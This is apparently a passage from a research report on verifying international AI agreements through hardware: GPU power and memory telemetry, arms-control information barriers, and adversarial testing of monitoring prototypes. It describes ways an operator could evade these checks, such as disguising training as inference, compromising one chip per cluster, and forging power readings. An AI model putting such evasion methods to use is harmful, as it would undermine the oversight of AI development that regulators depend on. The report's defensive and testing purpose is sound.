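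Some of these problems would matter less if the first systems had a more modest aim. A commenter on the forum version of *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute* argued that early defences only need to give a warning and should rely mainly on coarse classification of workloads. Traffic limits suit that aim and are nearly ready for a trial on a realistic cluster. But they would not show which model was running, so they could support a pause in large-scale training but not a treaty that allows only approved models.

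For a treaty of the second kind, the most informative next step would be the small demonstration that the gateway paper proposes. It would use one server to run a model, one gateway built from reprogrammable chips, and one server to rerun the samples. If the three machines could reproduce every byte that left the first server, the largest known hidden channel would be closed at that scale. If they couldn't, developers could use the unexplained bytes to estimate how much data a cheater could still hide.

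## Recruiting academic hardware-security researchers

University hardware-security groups know how to read secrets from a chip's power use, find hidden circuits and defeat tamper sensors. Developers of enclosures, taps and guarantee processors need all these skills, but few of the academics who have them work on AI governance. A workshop in 2024 tried to interest the field, and at least two university teams have since published research on checking how people use AI chips.

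### The August 2024 workshop

The Center for AI Safety brought together researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy in August 2024. Aidan O'Gara and nine co-authors wrote up the discussions in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Six of the ten are university hardware-security specialists: Vincent Immler, Aydin Aysu, Kanad Basu, Shivam Bhasin, Stjepan Picek and Ankur Srivastava. The paper's acknowledgments list other academics who took part, including Daniel Holcomb, Berk Sunar, Patrick Schaumont, Sanjit Seshia and Simha Sethumadhavan.

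The paper covers four mechanisms, most of which policy institutes had already proposed, and adds possible attacks and research questions:

| Mechanism | A possible attack | A question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training and inference | Add irrelevant calculations, or split the work among data centres | Which measurements still identify AI work when the operator disguises it? |
| Limits on connected chips | Break into a few chips and use them to link separate clusters | Can a regulator change the limit later without creating a security hole? |
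| Location checks | Extract a chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else | How accurate can the checks be near countries under export controls? |
| Offline licences | Use one licence twice, or on several chips | What should the chip count, and can it count securely? |

The attack on connected chips could make evasion much cheaper than breaking into every chip. If breaking into one chip costs $50,000 and a cheater owns ten permitted clusters of 1,000 chips each, breaking into all 10,000 would cost $500 million. But the clusters can train a model together by exchanging only their averaged updates, so breaking into one chip in each cluster might be enough, which would cost $500,000.

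O'Gara and colleagues also explain that developers can't simply reuse existing research, because much of it concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Smart-card researchers may still be the best people to recruit, because they are used to suspecting the person who holds the device. A pay-television company, for example, has to protect its cards from its own subscribers.

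Some of the problems are small enough for a doctoral student. A licensed chip must keep count of the licences it has used, even after someone cuts the power. Flash memory can store the count without power but wears out if the chip rewrites it too often. The chip could save the count every hour, with a capacitor to power one more save when the power fails. Or it could permanently burn a tiny fuse for each licence. A student could try either method on a reprogrammable chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest such chips as a starting point for some tamper-resistance tests if AI chipmakers won't cooperate.

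### What the grant recipients have published

The Survival and Flourishing Fund names the universities in its 2024 flexHEG round but not the research groups, so matching grants to people takes some guesswork.

The joint grant to Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst is the easiest to match to a paper. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to tell how heavily a GPU is working without trusting the chip, its firmware or the server. Three of the four authors are at WPI, and the fourth, Holcomb, is at UMass Amherst and attended the workshop.

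They tried four kinds of test. Three give the GPU continuous puzzles, which take longer to solve when the chip is busy with other work but also use a lot of power. The fourth checks the chip's memory and resembles Amodo's wipes, except that it runs alongside normal work:

1. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data.
2. At an unpredictable time, the verifier sends the GPU a new random number.
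3. The GPU combines the number with the stored data in a long calculation and returns the result.
4. A late answer suggests that the operator has moved the data to slower memory outside the GPU to make room for something else.

On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of test data, moving the data out delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion parameters didn't fit in memory alongside the data, and the test detected it from the delay. The test barely slowed the chip's other work, but an honest operator might want to use those 60 gigabytes of memory. A cheater could also have an identical spare GPU answer the test. Monfared and colleagues consider this acceptable, but a treaty verifier probably would not. They didn't measure how often the test would raise a false alarm or miss a cheater.

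The likely recipient at the University of Southern California is Mengyuan Li, who joined in 2024 and, according to Li's own page, works on confidential computing and attacks on processors. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which Li co-wrote, proposes overseeing AI models by observing the chip's activity while preserving privacy. The sept-usc code for *Wave* uses NVIDIA's own measuring tool to take readings related to the number of arithmetic operations. Monfared and colleagues avoid relying on a chip's counters because whoever controls the server can reset or forge them. A treaty verifier would therefore need some way to protect the readings.

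Oregon State's recipient is probably Vincent Immler, who won a best paper award in 2018 for an anti-tamper envelope, according to Oregon State University's *Vincent Immler*. Such an envelope is very close to what a flexHEG needs. But there is no public sign of a governance paper from Immler since the one about the workshop, and the university lists him as not accepting new students. The work may be slow or confidential.

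### Useful work done for other reasons

More academics study GPU security to protect cloud customers. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that an assistant professor, a doctoral student and an undergraduate found a way to corrupt an AI model in a GPU's memory. A cloud customer could use it to cut the accuracy of another customer's model on the same GPU from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. NVIDIA sent its customers a security notice in July 2025, and the protection it suggested slows machine learning by up to 10 per cent.

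Sabotaged memory matters for recomputation because it could make an honest prover appear to be cheating. The Toronto team worked on an RTX A6000, which uses a different kind of memory from the H100, so the finding may not apply to the chips a treaty would cover.

Other researchers are working on related problems. Zhenkai Zhang at Clemson studies how secrets leak between users of a shared GPU (Clemson University, *Cloud hacking threat sparks new research into countermeasures*). Yuanchao Xu develops ways to keep cloud users' data private and unaltered (UC Santa Cruz, 2026). Both have awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). A project in Darmstadt, Germany, is designing security circuits that engineers can reconfigure after a chip leaves the factory (CORDIS, *Sustainable security for computing systems*). This could help governments deal with flaws in a chip's silicon, which Baker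 and colleagues warn may force them to replace millions of chips.

A governance funder could pay one of these groups to add an experiment in which the machine's owner is the attacker. This would be cheaper than setting up a new group, and the academics could keep publishing for their usual audience.

### Why so few take part

One proposed explanation is that governance research doesn't help an academic career. Some evidence supports this. The paper from the workshop was presented as a ten-minute talk at an ICML workshop, and the Oxford group's gateway design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, also went to ICML. ICML is a machine-learning conference, so few people who hire hardware-security professors would have been in the audience. Research on attacks against widely used products is better rewarded. Li's earlier work on AMD processors led to security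 bulletins from the company and a runner-up award for best paper. But Li and colleagues presented *Wave* at ASPLOS, a leading computer-architecture conference, so governance research can appear at a prestigious conference.

It is unclear how many governance papers the specialist hardware-security conferences have accepted. A useful count would include only papers that assume the chip's operator may cheat and that aim to check or limit the use of AI. Under a looser rule, almost any paper on GPU security would qualify.

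There is stronger evidence that closed chip designs are an obstacle. Monfared and colleagues complain of secret firmware and the lack of standard ways to take measurements. The Toronto researchers nearly gave up because they could not inspect the GPU's memory, which manufacturers solder to the board. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends encouraging companies to publish the designs of their existing security modules, such as the system processor in NVIDIA's GPUs. Secrecy is a bigger problem for people building protections than for people attacking chips, because builders need to know what the chip does when nobody is attacking it, while attackers can still publish whatever they uncover.

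The price of AI chips is a barrier to only some of this research. Monfared and colleagues ran many of their tests on a T4, a small and fairly old GPU, and the Southern California group tested its code on two gaming cards as well as an H100. Anyone can rent a single H100, but cloud companies do not let customers open the server, attach probes or drill into the casing, so research on enclosures requires buying chips and probably ruining some. Most universities also cannot afford experiments on whole clusters.

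The field also lacks a standard problem. Monfared and colleagues report delays in milliseconds, while other researchers report the percentage of workloads they identify correctly. Nobody can tell from these figures which method would catch more cheaters. A doctoral student choosing a subject has no score to beat and no agreed description of the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues want more rigorous definitions of even basic terms such as "tamper-resistant".

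Short grants may deter academics, although it is unclear how long the 2024 grants were meant to last. An American doctorate usually takes about five years. If a student costs $100,000 a year including overheads, Oregon State's $271,000 would run out before the end of the third year. The NSF awards at Clemson and Santa Cruz are of a type that normally lasts five years. OpenGrants also lists a $600,000 NSF award to Li for auditable confidential computing, which is more than the $512,000 recommended for Southern California in the flexHEG round. An academic offered both kinds of funding might reasonably build a group around the public money and treat the philanthropic grant as an extra.

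Closed designs and the missing standard problem seem to be the best-supported explanations, but all this evidence is indirect. A funder could learn more, at almost no cost, by asking the academics who attended the 2024 workshop why they did or didn't continue.

### What has drawn researchers in

The workshop may have helped recruit academics. People from Oregon State, WPI and Amherst attended it less than two months before applications for the flexHEG round closed. All three universities then received grant recommendations, and Holcomb co-wrote a governance paper. However, most of the academics named in the workshop paper have no obvious connection to a grant, and those who applied may already have been interested. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how many the workshop recruited.

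Shared test hardware has produced a more measurable result. Amodo runs Side Channel Cloud, which gives security researchers access to GPUs with measuring equipment attached. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used one of the service's H200 chips. They clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

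The classifiers in Ansari's survey had been tested only on cooperative operators, so Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference. They made 680 more recordings using four disguises, which slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. When they trained the software on three disguises and tested it on the one left out, it caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the other, which mixed small updates to the model with a lot of decoy inference, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time.

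An extra rule, which looks for a brief drop in power while the chip updates the model, raised that to at least 98 per cent. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule to catch this disguise, and a cheater who knew about it would try to hide the drop. Every training recording also included a complete update, but a large training run might update its model less than once every five seconds, and then some samples would miss the drop.

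The shared chip has helped produce a useful experiment, but it is unclear whether it has attracted any university groups. Gargiulo worked with support from Pivotal Research, and Kulp is now at Intelligence Security Laboratories. Fellowships have also brought in individuals such as Gloria Z, who examined trusted execution environments in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) during a MIRI fellowship. A fellowship can produce a paper within months, but it doesn't provide a laboratory or a professor to train more students.

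Small academic grants are another option. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, funds university research, including security audits of trusted execution environments. A governance funder could offer to add money for projects that assume the hardware's owner is hostile.

Prизes have attracted researchers to hardware security in general. DARPA's contest drew more than 580 researchers, and the Darmstadt group has run a chip-security competition with Intel since 2018, which it calls the world's largest. It is unclear whether anyone has held a similar contest for verification hardware. Such a contest could start with recognising disguised training, because Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings, which teams could practise on. The organisers would need to make a secret set for scoring, preferably on several types of chip, since a program trained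 on recordings from one H200 might fail on another.

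## Using arms-control experience from national laboratories

Since about 1990, engineers at nuclear weapons laboratories have been trying to build a device that two hostile governments will both trust, because a treaty to dismantle warheads might need one. University researchers rarely have to do this. Many of the engineers' methods would also suit AI verification, although their devices check something much simpler than whether a data centre is following the rules.

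### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle some warheads, and its officials present a sealed container that they say holds one. Inspectors could check with a detector, because plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. But a detailed measurement also reveals the exact mix of plutonium isotopes, which the country may want to keep secret. Sharing a weapon's design could also breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons.

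The laboratories' solution is an information barrier, which releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) write in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* that the barrier must protect the design and that inspectors must be able to rely on the result. Protecting the design takes priority, so the host supplies the equipment. Inspectors under two earlier arms treaties, INF and START, used their own radiation detectors. With an information barrier, inspectors depend on the host's equipment, much like a verifier in a prover's data centre.

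The parties can use the device to check for an attribute, such as plutonium with more than an agreed share of the isotope plutonium-239. Or they can compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of an item that both sides already accept as genuine.

### A computer simple enough to inspect

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State built one of the first information barriers in the early 1990s and called it Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET). *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a gamma-ray detector connected to a computer that has no operating system and whose only memory is on four removable cards. One card holds the program, one holds the host's secret templates, one is working memory that goes blank when the power is off, and the fourth is supplied by the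 inspector.

The inspector's card contains an 8-bit check code for every 16-bit word of the program. The computer compares each word with its code before running it, and stops if they don't match. This check is fairly weak because there are 65,536 possible words but only 256 codes, so about 256 words share each code. A forger who knew the formula might write a false program out of matching words. The two sides therefore also compile the agreed source code separately and compare the results byte by byte.

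According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, CIVET checked warheads and their components in several exercises and demonstrations for the US Department of Energy.

Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico finished the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) in 2001. Its computer sits in a welded steel case, and a steel plate divides it into two halves. The "red" half handles the secret measurement, and the "black" half runs the keypad and screen. An inspection has six steps:

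1. The inspector spends about ten minutes scanning the case for holes. The scan also confirms the pattern of metal crystals in the welds, which is different for every case.
2. The inspector types in a number. Each half calculates a hash of its software and that number, and the inspector compares the results with those from an identical machine that has the correct software.
3. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, which the red half combines to make a secret signing key. Neither side has both numbers, so neither can work out the key.
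4. The machine measures an accepted warhead component, subtracts the background radiation, and sorts the remaining gamma rays into 17 energy groups. It signs the result, which becomes the template.
5. Later, the machine checks the signature, measures another container and compares it with the template.
6. The red half sends a code number to the black half as flashes of light through a pinhole in the plate. The black half displays the fixed message for that number, which tells the inspector whether the container matched.

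In step five, the machine divides the difference in each energy group by the expected uncertainty, squares the result, and averages the squares across all groups. An average below 4 counts as a match. For example, a container passes if every group is off by 1.5 times the expected uncertainty (an average of 2.25) but fails if every group is off by 2.5 times (an average of 6.25). In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) find it remarkable that so few numbers (16 by their count) are enough to identify a component.

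### How both sides come to trust one device

A machine that has measured a warhead may still contain secrets, so inspectors have to take apart identical copies instead. Vanier and colleagues suggest choosing parts at random from a large batch, installing some and testing others to destruction.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies of a device, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and five to dismantle. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector uses it and a 50 per cent chance that the inspector dismantles it and discovers the fraud. Rigging two copies lowers the host's chance of success to about 9 per cent, because if the inspector uses one, they are likely to dismantle the other. This assumes that the inspector would recognise a rigged copy, and that nobody can alter the chosen copy before it is used.

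Review by the other side's experts also helps. A team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics studied CIVET in a project sponsored by the US Department of Energy. The team liked its simple hardware, detailed documentation and lack of an operating system. It also listed ways to cheat, such as hiding a memory chip in a part that looks like a capacitor, and ways to detect cheating. For instance, an inspector can find a hidden battery by measuring the voltage when the machine is off.

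The Russian experts were less happy that the programmers had used commercial tools, including Microsoft compilers, without a description of how those tools worked. This is a serious gap, because a compiler can insert a back door into the programs it produces. Comparing the two sides' copies wouldn't reveal the back door if both had used the same compiler.

Sandia's engineers found problems in their own design too. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* reports that the first version left the unit that digitises the detector's signal outside the protected case, and that a chip inside the case held data the software check did not cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third. A developer of AI monitors will probably need several versions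 as well.

### Norway and the cobalt bomb

In 2007, Norway and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) began developing an information barrier together, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what British experts may tell Norway about Britain's. According to Norway and the United Kingdom (2010), this was the first time a nuclear and a non-nuclear state had tried to collaborate on such research.

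They agreed on one design and each built a copy. The device shows a green light if the declared material is present and a red light if not. The host can swap any module before use so that the inspector can examine the original. After use, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the data.

The two countries tested the device in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, with Norway playing "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and British experts playing the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The device gave a green light all four times the inspectors used it. The inspectors also sealed rooms and containers with glue containing random specks of glitter, which they photographed so that they could tell if a seal had been replaced.

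Some of the practical problems were mundane. Seals peeled off the painted walls, and there were so many seals that checking them took a long time. The hosts were short of staff, and at times the inspectors outnumbered them and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams noticed opportunities for the host to cheat, but doubted that a real host would have relied on opportunities it couldn't predict.

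The exercise left out the hardest part, because the players only pretended to authenticate the host's equipment. The green lights show that the device could work in the field, but not that a suspicious inspector should believe it. The checks also couldn't confirm that the object was the declared bomb, since a box containing the right kind of plutonium is not necessarily a warhead. Arms-control specialists call this the initialisation problem.

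For a second exercise, in December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited an AWE site. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the British hosts had been told to put security first and to wait for requests. They gave the inspectors no floor plans, would not explain how the warhead container was made, and used ambiguous terms. The inspectors left without understanding how the facility fitted into the dismantling process. The two governments concluded that the parties should agree on procedures and vocabulary before any site visit.

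FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* similarly reports that an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process.

The Norwegian and British team tested its device with real plutonium at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 2012, and later improved its accuracy. In 2015 the two governments still called it a research tool and expected it to be challenging to use in real inspections.

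### What carries over to a data centre

Most parts of a warhead inspection have a rough counterpart in AI verification:

| Warhead inspection | AI data centre |
|---|---|
| A container that the host declares | A job that the prover declares |
| Gamma-ray detector | Network tap that records hashes of the traffic |
| Template of an accepted warhead | Hash of an approved model |
| The red half of the computer | MIRI's sealed evaluation environment |
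| "Match" or "no match" | A minimal verdict on a sampled job |
| Seals and cameras in the dismantling rooms | Seals and cameras on the racks |
| Cobalt in place of plutonium | An openly available model in place of a secret one |

START also let inspectors continuously monitor what passed through the gates of certain sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring chips that enter and leave data centres in the same way. It estimates that this could be ready in less than two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them.

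The initialisation problem is easier to solve for a model than for a warhead, because a verifier can use a hash to check whether a model is the one that passed the agreed tests. However, the hash doesn't show whether the developer has a more capable model that it never submitted.

The comparison has other limits. TRIS keeps its programs on one-megabyte chips that nobody can rewrite while they are inside the machine. Software for checking AI would have to change whenever the rules or the models did, and both sides would have to examine every new version. It would also need much more complex processors. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have not managed to build mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. Sandia's Padilla, in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, likewise calls the difficulty of authenticating an electronic information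 barrier the crux of verifying disarmament.

The 2009 exercise also needed only four answers, whereas Cankaya expects AI verification to screen millions of jobs a day. If a rigged device leaked one bit with each answer, a million answers could carry 125 kilobytes, enough for passwords and encryption keys.

The device could instead release one verdict for a whole batch of jobs, but then a single false alarm would make the whole batch fail. If the device wrongly fails one compliant job in 10,000, a batch of 3,000 has a 26 per cent chance of a false alarm. With only four measurements, the chance is 0.04 per cent.

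AI secrets are also easier to use once someone has stolen them. A country that learned the design of a warhead would still need plutonium and a factory, whereas one that copied a model's weights could run the model on any suitable chips. An intact seal on a container is evidence that the warhead is still inside. Seals and cameras can keep track of chips in the same way, but not of models, because someone can copy a model without breaking the seal on its server.

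*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm. An information barrier could confirm that a model is on an approved list, but the parties would need another way to decide what belongs on the list.

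The laboratories' procedures therefore look more useful than their devices. CIVET's processor could not rerun a frontier model, but a verifier could insist on choosing network taps at random and dismantling some of them. Cankaya wants the taps' optical parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

### What the laboratories are doing on AI

It is unclear whether any of the main weapons and arms-control laboratories had a funded project on verifying AI agreements by late 2026. Their best-known AI projects are about building and using AI.

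| Laboratory | Relevant arms-control work | Public AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia | TRIS, and tags and seals for treaties | A model trained jointly with Los Alamos and Livermore, and AI for science |
| Los Alamos | Hosted a 1997 demonstration of template matching, and reviewed the American and British exercise | The joint model |
| Lawrence Livermore | A former employee wrote some of CIVET's analysis software | The joint model |
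| Pacific Northwest | Published requirements for information barriers in 1999 | No verification project identified |
| Brookhaven | CIVET | No verification project identified |
| AWE | The device and exercises with Norway | No verification project identified |

The joint model comes closest to hardware-enabled AI governance. Sandia News' *AI and Computing* describes a prototype that the three laboratories trained on data they can't easily share, with each keeping its own data private. But the laboratories are partners who want the same result, so the prototype doesn't need to detect cheating.

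National laboratories also receive money for AI work that does not count as spending on verification. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to develop AI models with industry. Sandia also works on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. The Albuquerque Journal reports that Sandia's share of the programme's funding was not disclosed.

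Several proposals would bring nuclear arms control and AI verification together. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommended developing affordable ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets. It also recommended that governments set up an incomplete verification system early, so that they could quickly close the gaps if they later found the political will. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), an essay by Panda and James McKeon, proposes discussions between nuclear and AI verification experts rather than a laboratory project.

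A few people work on both arms control and AI governance. *Verification for International AI Governance* has a co-author from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, now has a policy role at Sandia and discussed AI and nuclear weapons on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Neither connection is evidence of an institutional programme.

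### Mandate, clearance and sponsor

Sandia's mission covers part of what AI verification needs. According to the National Academies, the laboratory develops radiation detectors, tags and seals for current and future arms-control treaties, and tests ideas in exercises with foreign partners. This work is close to designing a seal for a server rack, but less close to designing a network tap. It is also uncertain whether officials would treat an AI agreement as arms control when they set the laboratory's budget.

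Secrecy need not stop laboratory employees from sharing designs with foreign engineers, though it could make sharing harder because many employees hold security clearances and work on classified subjects. Norway and Britain kept their project unclassified by using cobalt and a generic mock-up of a weapons site, and Russian experts were able to study CIVET in detail. An AI project could likewise use an openly available model on ordinary servers. Publishing the resulting designs would be a separate policy choice.

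The lack of a sponsor is probably the biggest obstacle, since a department that wanted the work done could pay for it and change the mandate. The Energy Department paid for the study of CIVET, and the British defence ministry and the Norwegian foreign ministry oversaw their countries' joint project. No department has an equally clear responsibility for AI verification, and officials have little reason to fund equipment for a treaty that nobody is negotiating. Panda argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical.

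A private donor could start by paying for an exercise like the one in 2009, without the laboratories' formal involvement. Retired laboratory staff could inspect a few servers running an open model, and engineers from a country without a leading AI company could act as the third party. If ten people spent six months on it at $200,000 a year each, the labour would cost about $1 million. Unlike in 2009, the players should actually authenticate the equipment, and the hosts should secretly tamper with some of it to see whether the inspectors notice.

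## Testing prototypes against skilled attackers

A demonstration shows that a device works under conditions its builders chose, but a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could study the device for years, practise on copies, and attack only after finding a weakness.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a strong result but leaves a lot open. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of an H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Unlike earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, Kimpson's learned only the chip's permitted work (serving a model and sitting idle) and raised an alarm when the current looked like anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

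The 188 episodes are not a random sample of what cheaters do, because they all used the same kind of disguise and cheaters don't pick their methods at random. If they were, one could say with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1.6 per cent of cheating episodes. The monitor also did well on short samples of four other disguises, but Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector. Such an operator could be much harder to catch. Kimpson cites an earlier detector that was 98 per cent accurate overall but caught only 43 per cent of one kind of disguised training when the cheater knew how the detector worked.

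The monitor also depends on a recording of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would know something was wrong. When Kimpson added training to the recording, the monitor raised no alarm during hidden training. Testing the monitor with some undisguised training did not always expose the problem. Testers should look hardest for silent failures like this, because nobody will notice them in normal use.

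### What a credible test needs

Testers need a claim that they could prove false. One of Lucid Computing's examples is that a cluster "ran only inference during the reporting period". The claim should also specify the attacker. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA's claim excludes advanced physical and side-channel attacks. A chip could therefore pass a fair test of that claim and still be unsuitable for a data centre that a rival state owns.

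Someone other than the builder should choose the attacks, since builders have usually defended against the ones they thought of. Longview Philanthropy wanted testers to work closely with a device's developers. This doesn't have to compromise the test if the developers supply documents and answer questions but don't see the attack plan.

Testers should also know how the device works. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* makes a convincing case for this. Two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting a detector before accepting it, so a cheater would get the design without stealing it. A test in which the attackers have to guess how the detector works is therefore too easy to pass, although the parties could still keep the timing of measurements and the choice of samples secret.

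Physical access is harder to arrange. A state could practise on replicas undisturbed, but Cankaya expects cameras, sensors or guards to watch the installed equipment. A realistic test might therefore have two stages. The attackers would first practise on their own copies, breaking as many as they liked. They would then attack a guarded system and lose if anyone noticed, because a covert adversary fails if it sets off an alarm, even if the attack otherwise works.

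This testing takes time and money. Five specialists at $200,000 a year each would cost $1 million a year. The GPUs in one spare eight-chip server would add $240,000, at $30,000 per chip.

Testers should also measure how often the device falsely flags an honest operator. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is good for an experiment. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but even a rate a hundred times lower would leave inspectors with about 110 false alarms an hour. Cankaya wants tests to identify the typical false alarms and their causes before deployment.

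Finally, the parties should agree, before anyone knows the result, to publish it. The report should give the attackers' hours, equipment and access, because "no successful attacks" could mean that they tried for a year or for an afternoon. Longview wanted tests that would also convince non-technical observers. A minister may not be able to judge a paper on chip security, but can understand that six experts spent a year with ten copies of a prototype and never ran a forbidden model undetected.

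### Lucid's European testbed

Lucid's planned testbed, two eight-chip H100 servers in a government-funded research institute, meets several of these conditions on paper. The programme lasts 18 months and covers three claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Attacks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing happens | A server identity anchored in hardware, with a physical audit of the location | Substituted components and physical tampering |
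| How the operator uses the chips | A signed list of jobs, checked against power and network readings | False power readings and hidden network traffic |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation by trusted execution environments | Forged attestation |

An added control module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of other components and signs the power readings. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper limit incoming and outgoing traffic and record measurements of it without keeping its contents. Another computer in the cluster, the Assurance Node, compares this evidence with the operator's list of jobs. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one, which makes it hard to remove or change a receipt without leaving a trace.

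Lucid Computing hopes that overlapping layers will catch a cheater who defeats one of them, so the most useful test report would show which layers detected each attack. If the network card caught everything and the power readings caught nothing, a developer could save money on the power sensors but would know that the system had no real backup for the network card.

The best part of the plan is that the institute chooses the attacks and Lucid repairs the flaws, under a publication rule agreed before testing. The institute also runs the cluster, so its attackers could have the same access as a real operator. But it may not want them to disrupt its users' work or reveal weaknesses in its own machines. The published rules should list any attacks it forbids for these reasons.

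Lucid has set four targets:

- The system estimates computing from power use to within 10 per cent on H100 benchmarks.
- It detects an unauthorised move of the GPUs.
- It detects network traffic above the approved limits.
- Lucid fixes every known vulnerability rated high or critical that the tests find.

These are sensible engineering goals, but meeting them would not show that the system can withstand attacks by a state. A consistent error of 10 per cent equals 1.6 chips in the testbed, but 10,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000. The benchmarks also measure accuracy when the readings are genuine, so the attacks on the readings matter more than the benchmark results. The target for fixing vulnerabilities would be easiest to meet if the attackers found none. None of the targets limits false alarms.

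Lucid acknowledges the project's limits. It describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips as unsolved, and considers the number of added devices and ensuring their proper installation the hardest parts. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips would require 12,500 servers, and someone would have to install and inspect the equipment on each one. The testbed also cannot show what happens on computers that are undeclared or lack the equipment, and it will measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them.

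As of December 2026, there are no public results. This is not a bad sign in an 18-month programme, especially since Lucid cites Amodo's view that adversarial testing is among the least developed parts of the field. It is unclear which institute is hosting the project and who is funding it. Lucid should disclose both before the results appear, because outsiders need to know the host and funder to judge the testers' independence.

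Lucid also has space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, where researchers can install monitoring equipment. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, access is free for qualified researchers who commit to publishing their results. The site has one cabinet and no guaranteed GPUs, so it suits tests of cabling, power sensors and physical access better than tests of a complete system.

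### Dedicated teams and contests

Longview's 2025 call suggested three ways to organise attacks:

| Format | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | Enough time to learn a complicated system and attack it physically | The team may share a blind spot |
| Closed contest among vetted teams | Several groups attack independently, with equipment and expert help | Each team needs hardware and money |
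| Open contest | Anyone can try an unexpected idea | Most entrants have little time or equipment |

Together, participants in DARPA's 2020 contest spent as much time on it as six or seven people would work in a year. A dedicated team could have used those hours to build on its own discoveries, but the contest split them among hundreds of people.

If two teams in a closed contest work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, which one team working alone could not provide. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same. The second team found four of the first team's ten flaws, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different ones, which leaves about six. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

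Open contests work best when the target is cheap. At the end of July 2025, Raspberry Pi invited the public to attack the encryption that protects secure boot on its RP2350 chip by using signals the chip gives off while it runs. According to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, nobody had won after almost six months, so the organisers removed one of the chip's defences and continued the contest.

When nobody wins a contest, the organisers can still learn from it by removing a defence and letting attackers try again. If the attackers then succeed, that defence probably matters. If they still fail, the remaining protection may be strong, or too few skilled people may have tried. The number of serious attempts is unclear, and a spy agency that had already found a method would not have entered. The result also covers only one part of an inexpensive chip, though many governance mechanisms build on that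 part, secure boot.

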